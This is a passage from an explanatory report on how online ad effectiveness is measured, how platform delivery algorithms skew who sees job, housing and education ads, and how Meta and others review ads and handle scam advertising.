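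In the experiments, 1,160 of the 1,673 outcomes that advertisers measured rose by more than chance would easily explain. But the typical effect on final steps was tiny, about two extra conversions for every 10,000 people who saw the ad. The advertisers in the sample had also chosen to run large experiments, and they may be better at advertising than the rest.

### Why an A/B test can pick the wrong ad

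Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare two versions of a campaign. The platform randomly assigns people to be eligible for version A or version B, but its software then selects who in each group sees the ad, based on who is most likely to respond to that version. The two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery. Many advertisers assume that the tests work like medical trials, with similar people seeing each version.

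Automated delivery can reverse the result of an ad test. Suppose a shoe shop tests a picture of a mountain trail against a picture of a city street, and the street picture sells better to both keen runners and casual walkers. Runners buy 5% of the time after seeing the trail and 6% after seeing the street, while walkers buy 1% and 2% of the time. But the software shows the trail to an audience that is 80% runners and the street to one that is 80% walkers. If 1,000 people see each picture, the trail gets 42 sales and the street gets 28. The manager picks the trail and can't notice the mistake, because the platform doesn't show her which viewers are keen runners.

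Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that ads in the same test reached different mixes of men and women. They were helping the city of Detroit recruit staff in 2018, and tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 47.4% of the audience for a patrol officer ad and 52.2% for a domestic violence unit ad, although the researchers had set no preference for either sex. The difference is small, but a larger worry for experimenters is that the software also sorts people by many other traits, and the platform reports few of them.

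Meta's researchers reply that the tests are meant to work this way, because an advertiser who intends to run the winning ad through the same software wants to know how the ad and software perform together. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of them Meta employees, examined 181,890 A/B tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). In 22% of their comparisons between groups, a user characteristic differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests with a no-ad control group, gaps that large appeared in 0.16% of comparisons.

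The reply is fair, within limits. The shoe shop can sensibly use an A/B test to choose between two ads for Meta, but it shouldn't use the result to choose a picture for a billboard, because no software will find the right audience there.

Burtch and colleagues also found that advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions identical audiences, budgets, bidding and placements. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions, and those three showed no imbalance. The researchers also found none in 17 more tests from a longer period, or in one they set up themselves. In their own test they fixed the placement by hand, which an advertiser can't do without losing Meta's Advantage+ status.

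Meta's A/B test counts only conversions that Meta attributes to the ads, so even in a perfectly balanced test, a campaign can do better by reaching people who were going to buy anyway. If Meta's 15 comparisons of Advantage+ with ordinary campaigns counted purchases this way, the 12% saving per purchase might partly reflect Advantage+ reaching more of these people.

### What a holdout fixes, and how many people it needs

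A randomised holdout is a group of people, chosen by chance, from whom the platform withholds the ad. On Facebook, the ad still competes in their auctions. When it wins, the platform shows the runner-up instead, which is what those people would have seen if the campaign didn't exist. The advertiser then compares all purchases in the two groups, whether or not the attribution rule credits them to the ad. Because the groups are random, regular customers are equally common in both, and their purchases cancel out.

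A holdout measures only a campaign's effect on the people it reached. Braun and Schwartz warn that if an advertiser runs a holdout for each of two ads, each result is sound, but the difference between the results still reflects both the ads' content and the different audiences they reached.

The main cost is the number of people needed. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

- people in each group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

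Here p is the average chance of buying and d is the difference the ad makes. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For the shop's newcomers, p is about 0.02 and d is 0.02, so 800 people in each group are enough. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed. Testing an ad closer to the Facebook medians, which raises purchases from 40 to 42 per 10,000 people, requires about 1.6 million people in each group.

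Advertisers don't like withholding ads from half their audience, so most hold out less. In the second example, a 10% holdout would cut the number of people who miss the ad from 1.6 million to 0.9 million, but the test would need 9 million people instead of 3.3 million. The median Facebook experiment had 7.4 million people and held out 10%, so it is unsurprising that about 40% of the results for final steps were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

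### Software that learns from experiments

People made this mistake long before they automated their bidding. eBay's managers paid for ads on their own company's name until someone tested the ads. Marketers also misread tests. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* reports older research in which 57% of them analysed A/B test data incorrectly. Unlike a manager, software can learn from thousands of experiments at once.

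Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict the incremental effect of campaigns that had no holdout. Its inputs include reported figures such as clicks and sales credited to the ads, which measure the causal effect poorly but help predict it. In the April 2026 version, the model explains 88% of the variation between campaigns in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click attribution.

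The improvement in decisions is smaller. If a manager keeps campaigns above some threshold and drops the rest, the model leads to a different choice than a real experiment would in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click. The model explains only 72% of the variation for advertisers outside its training data, and its score falls by about 21 percentage points when it predicts for a year missing from that data. A platform that relied on such a model would have to keep running experiments.

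Amazon uses a version of this method. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the simplest form, if an experiment shows that a campaign caused 900 sales and the attribution rule credited it with 1,000, later counts are multiplied by 0.9. A single multiplier corrects the total but doesn't change the ranking. In the shoe shop's case, the ads caused 20 of 130 credited sales, a multiplier of about 0.15, and after the correction the regulars would still look more than three times as good as the newcomers. Amazon therefore combines several attribution models to score each ad a buyer encountered.

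TikTok sells ads but also buys them to attract new users. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that attribution consistently credited these ads with more new users than experiments showed they had brought in. The company now uses experiments to correct the daily count for each channel, then divides the correction among individual campaigns. Li and colleagues caution that this last step doesn't measure what each campaign caused. After TikTok began using the corrected figures to move budgets, the share of credited users whom the ads had not brought in fell by about 15 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the new method caused the fall.

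Advertisers can switch on a Meta setting called Incremental Attribution, which directs Meta's delivery software towards conversions it predicts the ad will cause. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports that the system draws on thousands of past campaigns, so the advertiser doesn't have to withhold ads from anyone.

The best public evidence on whether Meta's incremental attribution setting works comes from Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments. Haus's *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) uses experiments to compare the extra return per dollar under this setting and the standard one.

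| Period | Incremental ÷ standard | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 |

In the first year the new setting appeared to do worse, though the uncertainty range includes no difference. In the second year it produced about 26% more. Part of the change comes from the mix of advertisers, because more of the recent tests came from brands that sell only directly to consumers. Those brands got a ratio of 1.38 in the second year, against 1.02 for brands that also sell in other ways, but both groups improved on the first year. Haus calls the number of tests modest and trusts the direction of the result more than the exact figure, which seems right.

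The wider evidence on automated buying is less clear. Haus' *Meta Is Changing Its Attribution Settings* reports that Meta's ads raised each brand's most important result by 19% on average across 640 experiments. That is well above the 5% median for final steps in the older Facebook experiments, but a few very successful campaigns can raise an average, and the brands chose different results to measure. In Marketecture's *Meta Advantage+ & Incrementality*, Haus' strategy chief explains that the same tests gave mixed results when Haus compared Advantage+ with campaigns set up by hand. Automated delivery does cause sales, but there is no good evidence that more automation reliably increases them.

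### Choosing the outcome and the test

The shoe shop's manager can't judge whether a particular man would have bought without the ad, but she can decide which sales the software should pursue. This choice is often in a menu about how to count conversions, but Haus points out that the count also feeds into targeting, so changing what counts as a sale changes who sees her ads. She could choose the incremental setting or exclude her existing customers. The exclusion is crude, since some regulars may need a reminder, but in the example it moves all the money to the people whose behaviour the ad changes.

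She can also decide when an experiment is worth running, and she should start from what the ad costs. If the ad costs 30 cents a person and an extra sale is worth €15 to her, the ad has to raise the chance of buying by two percentage points to pay for itself. Her €500 a day reaches about 50,000 people a month. If she also holds out a tenth of the eligible audience, and about 1% of people buy without the ad, a month's test can detect a rise of about 0.4 points. The test would miss a 5% lift, from 1% to 1.05%, but she doesn't need to detect one that small because each extra sale would cost her €600.

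An advertiser running an incrementality test should leave the campaign alone once the test starts. In AdExchanger's *Northbeam Adds The Third Leg Of The Attribution Stool With Incrementality Testing*, an executive at the measurement firm Northbeam complains that Meta's and Google's systems often restart learning after even a small change. With frequent adjustments, the advertiser would be measuring the campaign while those systems were still learning.

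Some practitioners think advertisers now rely too much on these tests. Search Engine Journal's *Why Incrementality Testing Alone Won't Fix Your Paid Media Budget* describes a customer who sees a Meta ad on Monday and buys through a search ad on Wednesday. It argues that both ads were necessary, that a test of either might show only a modest effect, and that brands have lost revenue by cutting channels because of such results. The example doesn't quite support the argument, because if the sale needed both ads, a holdout for either one would reveal the loss, as long as it ran past Wednesday and counted every sale.

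When either ad alone would have produced the sale, testing each ad separately shows no effect for either, and a manager who then cuts both loses the sale. To detect this, she needs to compare four groups: people who can see both ads, only the Meta ad, only the search ad, or neither. Meta and Google don't coordinate their holdouts, so she would have to switch the ads on and off by region, as eBay did. Ireland may not have enough regions for a shop her size to get a clear answer.

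## Who is shown which ad

The sorting that spoils A/B tests matters more when an ad offers a job, a home or a loan. A woman who never sees a job ad can't apply, and she has no way of knowing she missed it. Delivery skew is a difference between the people an advertiser allowed an ad to reach and the people the platform showed it to. It can arise even if nobody at the advertiser or the platform intended it.

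### How an audience becomes unequal

The most direct cause of differences in who sees an ad is predicted response. The prediction counts towards the ad's ranking score, so an ad that men are predicted to click will win more auctions to be shown to men. The model bases its predictions on past behaviour. If mostly men have clicked on ads for mechanics' jobs, those ads get a low score for a woman who would make a good mechanic, partly because fewer women have clicked on them.

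A prediction that one group will respond to an ad more often than another may be correct. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites earlier work showing that when the groups do differ in this way, dividing the audience evenly between them produces fewer responses, even if the model predicts perfectly.

Prices can skew who sees an ad even when two groups are equally interested in it. Suppose a college advertises an evening course that men and women are equally likely to join. An impression is worth the same to the college whoever sees it, so its software bids the same for everyone. But other advertisers compete harder for women, so each impression from a woman costs a cent more. The software can buy 1,000 impressions from men at each price from 1 to 4 cents and 1,000 from women at each price from 2 to 5 cents, and it buys the cheapest first.

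| Budget | Highest price paid | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Share going to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 1 cent | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| €50 | 2 cents | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| €110 | 3 cents | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |
| €190 | 4 cents | 4,000 | 3,000 | 57% |
| €240 | 5 cents | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |

The software takes no account of sex, yet with the smallest budget the ad reaches no women. If the college insisted on equal numbers with a budget of €50, it could buy 1,400 impressions from each group, or 2,800 in total instead of 3,000.

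### The experiments of 2019

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this price effect in a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser meant the ad to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that advertisers prize young women as an audience and bid up the price of reaching them, so software that looks for cheap impressions shows the ad to more men. They found the same pattern on other large platforms.

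Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effects of prices and predictions separately on Facebook, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To isolate the effect of budget, they ran the same ad for the same audience with daily limits from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The shift was in the same direction as in the college example, but women became the majority of the real audience, perhaps because Facebook had more female users than male.

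They then kept the budget the same and changed the ad's content. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, while the audience for one about cosmetics was over 90% women. The picture accounted for most of the difference, since changing the headline or text had little effect.

The software might still have been just following viewers' reactions to the pictures. To rule this out, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the image. Among all American users, the ads with stereotypically masculine pictures still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with stereotypically feminine pictures. Viewers couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures and predicting who would respond.

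Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. The audience for lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so they faced the same competition. Prices might have skewed every audience in the same direction, but they couldn't explain why the lumber and cashier audiences were so different. Audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% Black for some ads to over 72% for others.

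These results describe ads that the researchers placed and set up to attract clicks, so they don't show how skewed the average job ad is.

### Interest, qualifications and colleges

In 2021 Imana and co-authors tested a defence that a platform could offer for the lumber result, that more men are qualified for the work. They compared ads for jobs that needed the same qualifications at employers with different proportions of women. The Swaddle's *Men, Women See Different Job Listings on Facebook Due to Algorithm Bias* reports that women were more likely to see Facebook ads for a technical job at Netflix, which employs many women, than for one at a graphics chip maker, which employs fewer. The researchers concluded that differences in qualifications could not justify the gap. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites the study as evidence that platforms can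 reproduce the divide between men's and women's occupations whatever targeting the advertiser chooses.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. They paired for-profit colleges, whose students are more often Black, with public colleges that offer similar online degrees and admit most applicants. For example, they ran ads for Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, alongside ads for Colorado State University, where 7% are.

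In all six tests with neutral pictures, Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college's ad than for the public college's, and in five of them the gap was too large to attribute to chance. The gap was 7 percentage points in one test of the Strayer pair and 11 points in a test that used the colleges' own ads, which showed students' faces. The researchers also advertised DeVry University, which had faced legal scrutiny over its marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry's ad and 44% of the audience for the public college's ad.

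Here the harm comes from seeing an ad too often. Students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere, according to research that Imana and colleagues cite. The pairing rules out market prices as the cause, but it can't show that the model was wrong about who would click. Black users may respond more often to a college that has advertised to them for years. Even then, the software would extend the college's old marketing choices to people who had never dealt with the college.

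Google's ad delivery can be skewed too. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, delivery leaned consistently towards users Google labelled male. In early 2025 the researchers split the budget between campaigns aimed at different groups, so the agency could decide how much to spend on each.

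Google labels some users "unknown", and a simple split between men and women would exclude them. These users may be more likely than others to be poor or non-binary. The researchers' version included them and reduced the skew. It cost less than targeting everyone by sex, but more than ignoring sex.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to change how it delivers them. The result was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta introduced in 2023 and then extended voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that it compares two numbers for each group:

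- eligible ratio = the group's share of all ads shown in the last 30 days to people the advertiser allowed
- delivery ratio = the group's share of this ad's impressions
- variance = half the sum, over all groups, of the gap between the two ratios

This variance is roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the ratios to match. It differs from the variance used in statistics. For the college with a €50 budget, the delivery ratios are 67% for men and 33% for women. If men and women each normally receive half of the ads, the eligible ratios are 50% and 50%, and the variance is about 17%. Moving 500 of the 3,000 impressions from men to women would bring it to zero. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

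While an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for a particular viewer. A model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance to predict which adjustment will bring the ratios closer. It isn't given the viewer's sex or race. Meta doesn't tell advertisers when it has changed their bids or what the change cost them.

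The settlement sets targets for housing ads only. Among those with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81% must meet the same limit for race. Every four months Meta sends totals for each ad to Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta pays and the Justice Department must approve. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and checks it against the targets. It can therefore catch a missed target or bad arithmetic, but its compliance reports are weak evidence that Meta counted the impressions correctly, because Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test ads.

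The targets also leave room for poor results. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, its variance can be zero. Each ad also counts equally, however many impressions it receives. The race target allows 19% of ads to miss it. Imana and colleagues used data on political ads to estimate that, if these were the ads with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of all impressions. They don't claim that Meta has exploited either gap.

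The researchers tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one of each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were actually for things like hair products, golf and college courses. Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the system.

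These figures somewhat overstate how well the system works. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average audience of the corrected ads as the benchmark, and those ads would inevitably be fairly close to their own average. Still, ads that normally reach very different audiences reached similar ones, which is hard to explain unless the system works.

On average, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups it was comparing. When an advertiser's budget is fixed, some people who would otherwise have seen the ad don't see it.

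The voluntary extension to job and credit ads looks much weaker. The hair-product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with a job or credit label. The researchers tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that Meta applies a looser standard where the settlement doesn't bind it.

Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost advertisers less. But American advertisers can't use this method for housing, job or credit ads, because the platforms don't let them target those ads by sex or race. That rule prevents advertisers from deliberately excluding groups, but also from correcting the platform's skew, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

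The system was still running in 2026, according to Corpus and Koenecke. Meta had planned to add ads for insurance and financial products from January 2025.

### The Dutch and French rulings

The American settlement doesn't protect users in other countries. The campaign group Global Witness pointed this out when it took its own evidence to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. KVIA reports that the group had tested job ads in six countries. The ads were for real vacancies, with neutral wording and pictures. Men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

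On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The Institute held that the tests created a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had not rebutted it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, Meta also had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found. The Institute did not find age discrimination, which the complainants had also alleged.

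Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to explain how it would do so. Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its options, according to NDTV.

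The rulings have not visibly changed how Meta delivers job ads. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants called the ruling in their case a precedent because it was the first time a European equality body had confirmed that a big technology company had such a duty. The interview mentions no new safeguards at Meta, which had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

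### Is software easier to audit than a person?

People who bought advertising by hand discriminated too. Well into the 1960s, American newspapers printed job ads under separate headings for men and women. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that an advertiser could exclude people with particular "ethnic affinities" from seeing a housing ad on Facebook. Software applied the exclusion, but a person had to select it, and the choice remained in the campaign's settings, where an investigator could find it and ask who had made it.

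Facebook could also remove the option, and it later stopped American advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Neither approach works against delivery skew. The lumber and cashier campaigns were targeted identically, so an investigator who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong.

A written plan doesn't always reveal discrimination. A media buyer who wants to avoid Black readers can choose magazines that few of them read and say the space was good value. His plan records the choice but not the motive, and nobody can make him plan the same campaign again with one detail changed.

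Researchers can cheaply run repeated trials on advertising software. The 36 paired tests of Meta's system cost at most $1,440 in advertising. Such trials can expose a small bias that would be impossible to prove against one human buyer who plans a few dozen campaigns a year.

Outsiders get very little data on who sees an ad. Meta reports an ad's audience by age, sex and location, but not by race. The American researchers therefore used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They built an audience of Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, used the location reports to infer the race of the people who had seen the ad, and then swapped the areas to check the result. In the 2019 study, about a tenth of the deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, so the researchers couldn't classify them. The lawyer in the Dutch case suspects that ethnic origin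 also affects who sees job ads in the Netherlands, but the tests there could detect only differences by sex and age.

Outsiders also can't see the bids or the predicted response rates. They can show that two audiences differ and rule out some explanations, but they have to infer the rest. Meta has far more of this information, so it could audit its own delivery more thoroughly than anyone could audit a human buyer. Outsiders can test software more easily than they can test a person, but it is harder for them to find out the reasons for its choices.

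The Dutch ruling suggests a way around the problem. The complainants only had to show a large enough gap in their tests, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Meta then had to justify the gap.

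## How ads and the pages that carry them are checked

The job ads in those tests were honest, and the platforms approved them. Other ads promise impossible investment returns or use a celebrity's face without permission, and platforms try to catch these before they reach an auction. Advertisers, meanwhile, worry that an honest ad will appear on a page they would never have chosen.

### From submission to appeal

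When the Dublin shoe shop submits an ad to Meta, software examines the picture, the text, the targeting and the web page the ad leads to. Meta tells advertisers that this review is mainly automated, that people look at some ads, and that most reviews finish within 24 hours.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of tool. Rate limits stop accounts from acting as fast as bots do. Matching tools look for near-copies of pictures, text and links that Meta has already banned. AI models estimate how likely new material is to break a rule, and can remove it or pass it to a person. Before Meta lets a new tool remove anything, it records what the tool would have done and has people check the results.

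The same report gives figures for ads and shop listings on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, from January to June 2025.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 451,570 | 61% | 207,141 | 16% |
| Unacceptable business practices | 1,972,427 | 54% | 392,988 | 28% |
| Medical and healthcare products | 2,475,374 | 99.7% | 20,357 | 10% |
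| All reasons | 10,673,718 | 81% | 952,771 | 23% |

People had a larger part in decisions about fraud than about medical products, probably because software can recognise a pill more easily than a seller's intentions. These figures are shares of removals. Meta's figures don't include the share of all ads that a person looks at, which is probably much lower than 19% because most ads go through without trouble.

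Google doesn't give that share either. According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. Search Engine Land's *Google shares AI and human evaluating process for policy violations* confirms that people take part in the checks but gives no numbers. By the end of 2025 Google was reviewing most of its responsive search ads the moment advertisers submitted them, according to PPC Land, which leaves no time for a person to do the review.

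In the second half of 2025, TikTok's software acted without human review on 93.8% of the rule-breaking material it found in the EU, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* explains that the total of about 112 million removals includes videos, comments and product listings as well as ads. At 97.6% accuracy, the software would have made about 2.5 million mistakes in those six months.

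Platforms can review an ad again once it is running, often because a user has reported it. Advertisers can appeal, and Facebook has said it relies more on people for appeals than for the first review, according to Social Media Today. Viewers who complain have much less success than advertisers. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU made 306,193 requests for Meta to reconsider leaving up ads and other business content they had reported on Facebook. Meta removed 803 items, or about one for every 380 requests, compared with about one in ten for ordinary posts.

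Some of those people may have just disliked an ad. Meta acted much more often on reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that an EU country has approved to report illegal content. It removed content after 220 of their 254 notices about fraud on Facebook. Meta now has fewer people to read such reports. Its moderation staff for the EU, who cover all kinds of content, fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next count, Social Media Today reports.

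### How sure the software should be

A platform that blocks too readily shuts out honest businesses, and one that blocks too rarely lets scams through. Suppose the software puts the probability that an advertiser is a fraud at p. Letting the advertiser in costs H if it is a fraud, so the expected cost is pH. Blocking it costs R if it is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p)R. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

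- pH > (1 − p)R
- or, rearranged, p > R ÷ (R + H)

If missing a scam and wrongly blocking someone are equally bad, the platform should block anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraud. If missing a scam is four times as bad, it should block anyone with more than a 20% chance of being a fraud.

The formula also shows how a platform weighs the two errors, given its blocking threshold. If a platform blocks only above 95%, then R ÷ (R + H) = 0.95, so R = 19H. The platform is treating a wrongful block as 19 times as bad as a missed scam. Of every 100 advertisers that the software rates at 90%, the platform lets in 90 frauds to avoid blocking 10 honest businesses.

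Human review changes which ads a platform should block automatically. Suppose a wrongful block costs €100, a missed scam costs €300, and a reviewer can settle the case correctly for €5 while the ad waits. Without the reviewer, the platform should block any ad with more than a 25% chance of being a scam. With the reviewer, it should automatically approve ads only below 1.7%, where the expected harm is less than €5, and automatically block them only above 95%, where the expected cost of a mistake is less than €5. The reviewer should check the rest. A 95% threshold for automatic blocking can therefore be sensible, provided someone checks the doubtful ads before they run.

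### Scam ads at Meta

In November 2025 Reuters published the first of several articles based on internal Meta documents, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Staff also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

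Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Some caution makes sense, because a ban shuts out a whole business and a wrongful one does more harm than wrongly rejecting an ad. But a 95% threshold is justified only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent advertiser active, which is hard to defend if the harm from fraud includes victims' losses. In one case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock scam that recruited victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

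Meta loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, while victims bear most of the cost of a missed scam. The threshold for banning advertisers that costs Meta least is therefore higher than the one that would cost everyone least overall. Meta's staff similarly compared expected fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in every six months. Reuters reports that in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Revenue lost by blocking real scams counted towards that limit. Meta says the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

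If Meta was less than 95% certain that a likely fraudster was committing fraud, it charged that advertiser more to win an auction. It called this a penalty bid. This should drive out the least profitable scams first and leave the most profitable ones running. Meta says its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

Meta had people check suspicious ads from its large Chinese agencies, but the ads kept running in the meantime. If the reviewers were busy, the check could take days or never happen. Meta's staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Under Baum and Laux's test, which looks at what happens when the person does nothing, these reviewers were "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", because the ads ran unless someone stopped them.

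Horwitz tested this by buying ads through resellers of such agencies' accounts. His ads, which offered a return of 10% a week, began to go live within 20 minutes, although Meta has described an automatic 24-hour hold on new ads. They reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's Advantage+ software offered to write more tempting versions of them.

More determined enforcement seems to have worked while it lasted. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads' share of the company's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary.

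Better detection would not have caught every scam, because some did not violate Meta's policies. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% did. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as technology companies.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall is encouraging, though users can report only the scams they recognise.

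### Lawsuits and the European Commission

In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, alleging that it had misled users about how safe its platforms were (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Santa Clara County in California sued the company in May. Meta denied the county's claims and said it would fight them in court (Tech Times, 2026, *Meta Sued Over Facebook Scam Ads Targeting Seniors, Vulnerable Users*). Both lawsuits draw on the Reuters articles, so they don't independently confirm the figures.

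In its own investigation, the European Commission provisionally found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had listed scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the risk had barely changed.

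The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, to let users report suspicious ads in bulk and to share early warnings with banks (Xinhua, *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of annual revenue. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025 (WPXI, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*), so the fine could exceed $12 billion. A fine that large would change the comparison Meta's staff once made between fines and scam revenue.

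Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But the 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many scam ads Meta missed.

### When an honest ad lands on a bad page

On the open web, the shoe shop's bidding software bases its bids mainly on who the viewer is. Showing an ad to the same man may be worth as much to the shop on a gambling forum as on a newspaper's site, and if space on the forum costs less, the software will choose the forum. The manager has asked to avoid gambling pages, but the software can do this only if it has accurate information about each page's content. It may have little more than a web address and the seller's description.

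A keyword block is the simplest protection. The advertiser supplies a list of words, and the software doesn't bid if it finds one in the page's address or text. A block on "shooting" keeps a shoe shop's ad away from a murder report, but also from an article about a striker's shooting practice, which the shop's customers might well read. A block on "gambling" misses a betting page that mentions odds and tips but never uses that word.

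Verification firms, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, use software to classify pages in advance. They sell the ratings to advertisers, whose bidding software checks them before each bid. Code inside the ad then reports where it appeared and whether anyone could have seen it. The ratings are less reliable for pages that change quickly, such as live news blogs, or that the firm has never visited. Social platforms face the same problem with users' posts, and TikTok offers advertisers controls for avoiding certain kinds of posts.

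The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, tracks where its members' automated ad spending goes. ANA (2025) reported that 99.1% of the spending it measured went to low-risk pages and apps. If the same share of the shoe shop's €500 a day went to such pages and apps, at 3 cents a showing, about 150 showings a day would still appear on riskier ones.

### Sites made only to carry ads

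Some unwanted pages contain nothing offensive, so keyword blocks don't catch them. The owner of a "made for advertising" site might pay 2 cents for a link that brings in a visitor, show that visitor 20 ads at 0.2 cents each, and make a profit of 2 cents. The ads are cheap and easy to see, so an advertiser's software is likely to buy them if it is set to buy as many visible impressions as possible.

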